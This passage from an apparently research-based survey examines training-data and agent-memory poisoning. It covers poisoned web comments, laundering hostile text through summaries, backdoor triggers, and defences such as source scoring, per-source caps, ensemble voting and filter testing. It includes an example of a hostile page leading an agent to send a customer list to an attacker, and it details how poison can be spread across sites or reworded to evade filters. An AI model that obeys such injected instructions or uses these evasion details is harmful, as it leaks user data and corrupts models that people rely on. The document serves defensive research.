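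These results used poison formatted as a chat between user and assistant, which a filter could easily find. Without labels marking question and answer, the poison worked almost as well before tuning, at +18.2 points for the largest model with 0.1% poison. After tuning, this version, which looked most like an ordinary comment, had no measurable effect (−0.3 points).

Comments are also unlikely to supply 0.1% of a corpus's tokens. If the average page has 750 words, a 38-word comment makes up about 5% of it, so even poisoning 0.13% of all documents this way would poison only about 0.007% of the tokens. The experiment did not test whether 250 short comments could install a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' much longer documents did.

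The survival estimate is also limited because Graf and colleagues tested only one filtering pipeline and posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones. Another developer's crawler or filters could give a quite different figure.

### Scoring the visitor separately

A domain's score is little help in judging text from strangers who comment there. Graf and colleagues suggest that text extraction should recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately. Filtering them separately would treat the visitor, or at least the comment section, as its own source. Recognising comments requires the original web page, because plain text usually doesn't show where the article ends and the comments begin. Removing all comments would be simple for a news site but would empty a discussion forum, where visitors write everything.

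Another option is to give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. These are under 1% of pages by the figures above, so the loss would be small, but almost all of the affected text would be harmless.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing crawls of the same page and treating newly added visitor text as riskier. As with Wikipedia, this would give moderators time to remove hostile text. But many small sites have no active moderator, and a comment that nobody removes will look old by the next crawl. The researchers did not test any of these defences. They also note that WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could protect many sites at once.

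### Laundering through summaries and copies

Text can also get a higher score after publication, when a more trusted source repeats it. If a newspaper that scores 0.9 reprints a false story from an obscure site that scores 0.2, the story enters the corpus with a score of 0.9.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that save notes for later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page telling it to send a customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page and saves the summary as its own note. Weeks later a user mentions backups, and the agent follows the instruction because the instruction seems to come from the agent's own memory.

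An agent can hide the origin of an attacker's text by summarising it, and a trusted tool can do so by returning text that the attacker supplied. An attacker can also plant several items that appear to confirm one another. Rough equivalents in training data are synthetic rewriting, syndicated articles and networks like Pravda.

Louck ranks memories as untrusted, written by the agent, or trusted. Let D(x) be the rank that a defence gives to item x, and let τ be any combination of the three kinds of laundering. The defence is "malleable" if, for some x and τ,

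D(τ(x)) > D(x),

meaning that laundering alone can raise an item's rank. The theorem has three parts:

1. Any defence is malleable if it relies only on an item's content, or on a record of its ancestry that can be worked out from the content. An attacker can then use untrusted text to trigger an action such as a payment.
2. A secure defence must record each item's origin when the agent first saves it.
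3. It is enough to tie an item's authority to that origin permanently, and to let untrusted text trigger an action only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that specific action.

A computer checked these claims in every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. The check of the third part covered 3,270 states. Louck extends that part to larger systems with an argument partly checked by computer and partly done by hand. The first part follows almost directly from the set-up, which lets the attacker change everything that such a defence checks.

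The proof also assumes that the system correctly labels every item by the channel it arrived through, such as the user's own input or an authenticated tool, and that the attacker cannot forge the label.

The theorem's predictions held in tests on eight commercial and open models. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and with a defence that scored content, and 47% of the time with one that tracked ancestry. With Louck's own defence, none of the 192 attempts succeeded for any of the three kinds of laundering. Louck built the competing defences to represent their types, so the percentages do not measure particular products.

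Another test showed why confirmations must be independent. When an attacker controlled two trusted parties that shared an owner or data source, attacks succeeded 67% of the time if the system counted the parties separately, and never if it counted them as one. When the attacker controlled two independent parties, attacks succeeded 67% of the time under either counting rule.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports a related problem in software that shortens an agent's conversation history. It gives a mathematical limit on how well any check that reads only the text can tell laundered records from legitimate ones, and its measurements show that software already in use launders content.

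### How much of this applies to training data

The negative part of Louck's theorem applies here by analogy. A scorer cannot detect that a claim came from an untrusted site if it receives only the rewritten document, or if it relies on a link to the original that a processing step can drop. A developer should therefore record the original source before rewriting anything and give the new text the lowest score among its sources. In the newspaper example, the reprint would then keep the obscure site's score of 0.2.

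The safety guarantee of Louck's defence doesn't carry over to training data. The defence blocks an agent's actions but isn't designed to stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's answers. Training has no equivalent point at which to block anything, since a model learns from every document it is trained on.

The assumption that trust labels are correct is also much harder to meet on the web. A crawler can confirm which server sent a page, but an attacker's text can still come from the expected server through a bought domain, a Wikipedia edit or a visitor's comment. Karunanidhi (2026) makes a similar point about agent memory in *Utility Under Attack*, noting that Louck's work shows correct trust labels are "not free".

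Even correct source labels can be hard to use. Karunanidhi planted plain false statements amounting to 1.2% of an agent's memory, and the agent's accuracy on a standard test fell from 85% to 30%. Screening the content stopped none of the 360 false statements. The system also ranked memories partly by how far it trusted their origin, but at the default setting this made no detectable difference. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted memories were harmless. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same setting excluded them all, and accuracy fell to 4%. None of these agent studies involved training a model.

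A rule that gives rewritten text the score of its lowest-scoring source could, if applied strictly, exclude much of a corpus's synthetic data. For example, if a language model summarizes 20 pages and one has a poor score, the whole summary gets that score.

Rewriting can also remove a backdoor's trigger. Graf and colleagues tested poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger, in this case an artificial string, is present. After rewriting, 70% of the documents still contained the harmful content, but only 6.7% still contained the trigger. A trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as Hu and colleagues' file path, might survive more often.

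### Comparing the four routes

| Route | What the attacker needs | Measured or estimated effect | Most useful defence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domain | A registration fee | 0.01% of two image datasets for $60 | Hashes, or a new track record after a sale | Sales before the first visit, or that leave no record |
| Timed edit | An account and a predictable snapshot | 6.5% of edits to English Wikipedia | A delay before copying | Edits that nobody notices |
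| Comment | Open forms and thousands of posts | 0.13% of crawled pages | Separate treatment of comments (untested) | Sites that visitors write entirely |
| Laundering | A trusted party that repeats the text | 47–68% success against older agent defences | Keeping the original source's score | Unknown or wrongly labelled origins |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which route is the most dangerous. A bought domain can hold all 250 poisoned documents, but a developer who finds them can drop the domain. If an attacker leaves 6,300 comments on 6,300 sites, the 250 that survive will be on about 250 domains, and no domain score can separate them from the clean pages on the same domains.

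## Turning scores into a filter, and what it costs

Once every source has a score, the simplest rule is to drop all documents from sources that score below a threshold. A gentler rule keeps those documents but gives them less weight in training. The developer can also limit how much data any one source contributes, or have a person inspect doubtful sources. Poisoned documents are so rare that all of these rules mostly affect clean data.

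### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 225 poisoned documents and misses 25. It also removes about 10 million clean documents, so about one in 44,000 of the removed documents is poisoned. An inspector who spent a minute on each would need about 83 years of full-time work. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million for half of the removed documents to be poisoned.

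The 25 that remain may be too few to matter, since 100 documents failed to install the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500, and about 250 will get through. If R is the recall, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − R) documents, which is 25,000 at 99% recall. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. If the attacker finds a kind of document that the filter always accepts, 250 are enough.

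*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions, that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets but also flagged 5.4% of the clean data. At those rates, the filter would leave four poisoned documents in the billion-document corpus and remove 54 million clean ones. Three other filters in the same comparison caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison.

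For text, 90% recall may be too optimistic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples that resembled ordinary ones. Most configurations caught none of these examples.

### When deciding by source helps

A rule that wrongly drops 1% of clean sources still loses about 1% of the clean documents, so judging whole sources doesn't reduce that loss by itself. It helps by combining evidence from many pages. Suppose the billion documents are spread over 20 million sites with 50 pages each. The developer runs the same document filter on every page and drops a site when enough of its pages are flagged. The table shows what happens if the attacker puts 50 of the 250 poisoned documents on each of five sites, five on each of 50, or one on each of 250.

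| Flagged pages needed to drop a site | Clean documents lost | Poison removed: 5 sites | Poison removed: 50 sites | Poison removed: 250 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 395 million | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | Almost none | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A cut-off of ten removes all the poison when it sits on five sites, and it discards almost no other data. If the attacker instead spreads the poison across many sites, with one page on each, the developer can catch it only by discarding about 40% of the corpus.

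The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes on different pages of a site are independent, which is too optimistic. Ostendorff found that differences between hosts account for roughly half the variation in text-classifier scores. A filter that gives a low score to one page of a forum written in dialect will probably give low scores to most of the others, and the developer will drop the whole forum.

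The cost of a wrong decision depends on the site's size. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, study filters for documents that a chatbot retrieves, and use a standard rule from decision theory. If letting poison through does ρ times as much harm as blocking a clean document, the filter should block a document when its probability of being poisoned is above 1/(1 + ρ). Dropping a clean site of n pages costs n times as much as dropping one page, so for whole sites the threshold becomes

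n / (n + ρ).

With ρ = 1,000, the developer should drop a ten-page site if it has a 1% chance of being poisoned, but keep a 100,000-page platform unless the chance is above 99%. The rule therefore removes hobbyists' small sites on slight suspicion and gives attackers a reason to plant text on large ones. For a large site, it is better to score individual authors or subdomains and drop only the ones likely to be poisoned. The rule also needs true probabilities, and label errors shift a scorer's values away from them.

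### What current corpora filter out

Open corpora already use simple rules about sources. *Olmo 3* describes removing pages whose addresses contain banned words or parts of words, using lists from two earlier corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. The pipelines in *FLUX* (2026) and *From Data to Device* (2026), which covers a German language model, use UT1, a public blocklist of sites in categories such as adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. *FLUX*'s pipeline rejects every page on a listed domain before examining any text, which removed 0.26% of the data in one crawl sample.

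These lists can remove a poisoned site if it also distributes malware or falls into another listed category. None of the categories covers text planted to change a model.

Quality thresholds remove far more. The rule-based steps behind *Olmo 3* removed 76% of the initial pool. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a language model scored 322 million educational documents, and the pipeline kept only the 16% that were above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. The model judged accuracy from the text, so a plausible false statement could still score well.

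Removing another 1% to catch poison seems acceptable compared with these losses, but the effect on the model depends largely on which 1% the filter removes. If the selection is random, the trained model will hardly differ. If the filter removes most small sites or most writing in some dialect, the model loses material that the rest of the corpus can't replace.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested whether curation pipelines remove poison that people already serve to crawlers. They collected output from Poison Fountain, a public service that generates false text and faulty code for crawlers to collect. Three annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code files. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a reproduction of the filters used on the training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub.

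Zhang and colleagues also tested tarpits, tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. In one test, only 16.4% of tarpit text survived curation, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. They conclude that the curation pipelines filter by format without checking whether the content is correct. They measured only what survives, so the results don't show how this text would affect a model.

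A source rule could have removed some of the poisoned text. The Common Crawl archive held 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and a three-entry blocklist would cover them all. But Poison Fountain also lets website owners forward crawlers' requests to it. The crawler then receives poison from the owner's domain, while human visitors see the normal site. A scorer would give that text the site's existing score until somebody compared the two versions.

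The study's human annotators agreed closely with each other, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57. A developer who wants to replace human inspectors with a model should first measure how well it agrees with human labels.

### Giving doubtful data less weight

If ten documents at a tenth of the normal weight affected a model as much as one at full weight, cutting a source's weight to a tenth would force an attacker to plant ten times as many documents, just as a filter with 90% recall would. This may not hold for backdoors. Murphy and colleagues showed that trust weights can help with noisy data, but they did not test backdoors.

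Developers of large models also use weights to favour good data. *K2-V2* (2025) describes keeping a high-quality part of its web corpus separate so that the developers can sample it more often. If they repeat that part four times, any poisoned page in it is also repeated four times, so mistakenly giving a poisoned page a high score does more harm.

Karunanidhi's study of false statements in an agent's memory provides the clearest measurement of trust weighting. It is a single-author preprint about the author's own product, and it tests retrieval without training a model. For each of 120 questions, the memory held about 250 rounds of conversation, and the attacker added three false ones that reused the question's wording. The system retrieved 15 memories, which a language model used to answer the question.

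| Condition | Correct answers | Poison among retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.0% | 0% |
| Poison, trust ignored | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Poison, default trust weight | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Poison, larger trust weight | 47.5% | 8.8% |
| No poison, true evidence from untrusted channels, trust ignored | 85.8% | 0% |
| No poison, true evidence from untrusted channels, larger trust weight | 4.2% | 0% |

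The gain from the default weight amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. The system's scoring formula explains why it was so small. Leaving out some minor terms, a memory's score is

w_s · similarity + w_t · trust,

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. An untrusted memory u therefore outranks a trusted memory v whenever

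similarity(u) − similarity(v) > 0.7 · w_t / w_s.

The default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, gave a margin of 0.175. The poison copied the question's wording and scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the true evidence. This exceeded the margin, so the poison won. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544, and the poison usually lost.

The same margin applies to honest memories from untrusted channels. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so under the larger setting an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly still ranks below every trusted memory with a similarity above 0.456. When all the true evidence came from untrusted channels, trusted but irrelevant memories took all 15 places for every question. The model usually abstained, which is better than giving a confident false answer but makes the memory useless.

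A usable weight would need a margin larger than the poison's advantage over true evidence, but smaller than true evidence's advantage over irrelevant memories. Karunanidhi argues that the two advantages are about the same size, so no such weight exists for this kind of formula. The data don't establish this, because they cover only two settings. A margin of 0.35 might have done better than either setting, although an attacker who tested different wordings could probably gain more than 0.32.

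A pretraining filter that adds a source score to a text-quality score has the same problem. A well-written hostile page can pass despite its poor source if the source score has little weight, but with a heavy weight the filter rejects honest pages on unknown sites, however well written they are.

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the weight with a quota on untrusted memories, but has not built one. The quota would have to be below 20% to keep out any of the attacker's three false memories, which filled three of the 15 places.

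Liang and colleagues used trust differently, to defend against their own attack on GraphRAG, which answers questions from a network of facts. They added a sentence to each paragraph rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On one set of questions, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

The researchers assigned the trust ratings themselves, so this result shows what such labels might achieve when they are correct. Even then, the attack succeeded almost half the time. The trial tested only retrieval.

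### Limiting each source

Capping the number of documents accepted from each source limits poisoning even when the scores don't identify the hostile sources. If the developer accepts at most c documents per source, an attacker with k sources can contribute at most k·c. Planting 250 documents then takes at least 250/c sources, or 5 sources when c = 50 and 50 sources when c = 5.

In the corpus of 20 million sites with 50 pages each, a limit of five would discard 900 million documents and only force the attacker to register 45 more domains. The developer can do better by linking the limit to the score, allowing perhaps five documents from a new domain and thousands from one with a long record. New sources start with low scores, so an attacker must either prepare many domains or get hold of an established one.

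A limit also helps against text that attackers plant on other people's sites. If a site has 1,000 pages and the developer takes 100 at random, a comment planted on one page has a 10% chance of getting into the training data. The limit removes the same proportion of clean pages, but in most of Souly and colleagues' tests the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data, so the limit still protects the model.

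The limit has to apply to something the attacker must spend money or time to get. A domain's owner can create any number of subdomains for free, so an attacker could evade a limit that applied only to each subdomain. The developer can apply one limit to each subdomain and another to the registered domain above it, with exceptions for platforms whose subdomains belong to different users.

### Training separate models on separate sources

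Another way to limit a source's influence is to assign each source to one of t groups, train one model per group, and let the models vote. An attacker who controls b sources can then affect at most b of the t votes, however many documents those sources publish.

If the winning answer gets A votes and the runner-up gets B, each corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

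2b < A − B.

If 101 models vote 70 to 31, the gap is 39, so an attacker with up to 19 sources can't change the answer, but one with 20 could reverse it.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves a related bound for an attacker who plants individual examples. If all but a fraction 2δ of the models have an error rate of at most ε, the vote's error rate under attack is at most 3(2δ + b/t + ε). With t = 100, b = 5, 2δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 36%. The true error rate may be much lower, but the proof does not guarantee that.

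Sybil identities weaken both guarantees because b counts sources, not the people who control them. In the example with 101 models, the attacker needs only 20 domains, each in a different group. If the rule that assigns domains to groups is public, the attacker can choose names that land in different groups. The developer could instead put all new and low-scoring sources in one group. A thousand new domains would then control only one vote, but honest newcomers would have to share that vote with them.

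In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement, but grouped individual examples by estimated risk instead of by source. They changed the labels of 2% to 11% of the training examples in two datasets, one of emails and one of molecules, then trained between 3 and 33 small classifiers on the data. Their best method sent the riskiest examples to a single model and divided the rest evenly.

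On the emails, a single undefended model recognised an average of 80.4% of the spam. The risk-based vote added 2.0 percentage points, while a vote among models whose examples were assigned by hash added 1.4. Perfect knowledge of which examples were poisoned would have raised the risk-based vote's gain to 4.1 points. When at least 6% of the examples were poisoned, the risk-based vote achieved 58.5% of the possible gain and the hash-based vote achieved 34%.

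With 5% poison or less, the risk-based methods did slightly worse on average than the undefended model. On the molecule dataset, voting reduced the recognition rate from 79.3% to 72.2% even with perfect knowledge of the poison. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small and the poison being concentrated in a few regions of it. They tuned the risk cut-offs separately for each attack, which a developer facing an unknown attacker could not do.

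These numbers give little support for voting as a defence for language models, where a few hundred poisoned documents are a tiny share of the corpus. Each model would learn from only a fraction of the text, and the developer would have to run them all to answer each question. Votes are also harder to count when the answers are paragraphs instead of labels. The method looks more practical for a small classifier, such as the source scorer.

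### How to test a filter

A filter's test results mean little unless they were measured at the threshold the developer will use. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval systems and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at that threshold. Many detection papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a scorer rates a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one.

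A scorer can rank documents well and still fail as a filter, as one of Kumar and Sahaym's own experiments shows. They padded poisoned medical documents with meaningless filler to make them as long as the clean ones. Their scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its chosen threshold, the share of poison it missed rose from 0% to 98.6%. When they moved the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate, it missed 32.1%.

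The poison in a test can also be too easy to detect. In at least eight of the 21 evaluations, every poisoned passage contained the exact question that the attacker wanted to influence. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from such passages, a published filter's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, although the search system still retrieved 93% of them. A test of a source scorer would also be too easy if all the poison were on new domains that contained nothing else.

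The test should include an adaptive attacker who knows the scorer and has a fixed budget of domains, money and attempts. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's scorer worked got 97.7% of the poisoned documents past it. Their design also assumes that an outside system prevents Sybil identities, where one attacker poses as many sources. The open web has no such system, so the test should report how recall changes as the attacker adds domains.

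The test sources should come from domains and owners that don't appear in the scorer's training data. Otherwise, the scorer can succeed by recognising sister sites, as it could with many of Metric Media's local news sites in Waissbluth and Farid's study. Some of the test data should also come from later crawls than the training data. *CrediBench*'s links-only model fell to chance level after one month, which a test on October's sites alone would not have revealed.

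Measuring clean-data loss takes a large sample, because even a small false positive rate removes many documents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need to run the filter on about three million clean documents without a false alarm. An overall rate can also hide damage to particular groups, so the tester should report losses separately for small sites, new sites and different languages.

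Somebody should also read a sample of what the filter discards. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that most of the documents its quality threshold discarded were genuine news, recipes and articles. The filter had counted suspicious words against them, such as "bet", which appears inside the Turkish for "from concrete". The developers then loosened the threshold.

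The last part of the test is to train models on the data that passes. *TraceGuard*'s evaluation follows this order, measuring detection first and then the trained model's behaviour. A tester could train four models that differ only in their data:

1. The corpus without poison.
2. The corpus with poison and no filter.
3. The poisoned corpus after filtering.
4. The clean corpus after filtering.

Comparing the second and third models shows whether the filter weakens the attack, and comparing the first and fourth shows how much the filter harms the model when there is no attack. To test for a backdoor, the tester has to include the trigger in the prompts. Each comparison needs several training runs, because a weak backdoor can appear or vanish by chance.

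Few developers can afford this at full scale, and results may differ on small models. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean instruction tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. The tester should therefore use more than one model size and measure the attack before and after post-training.
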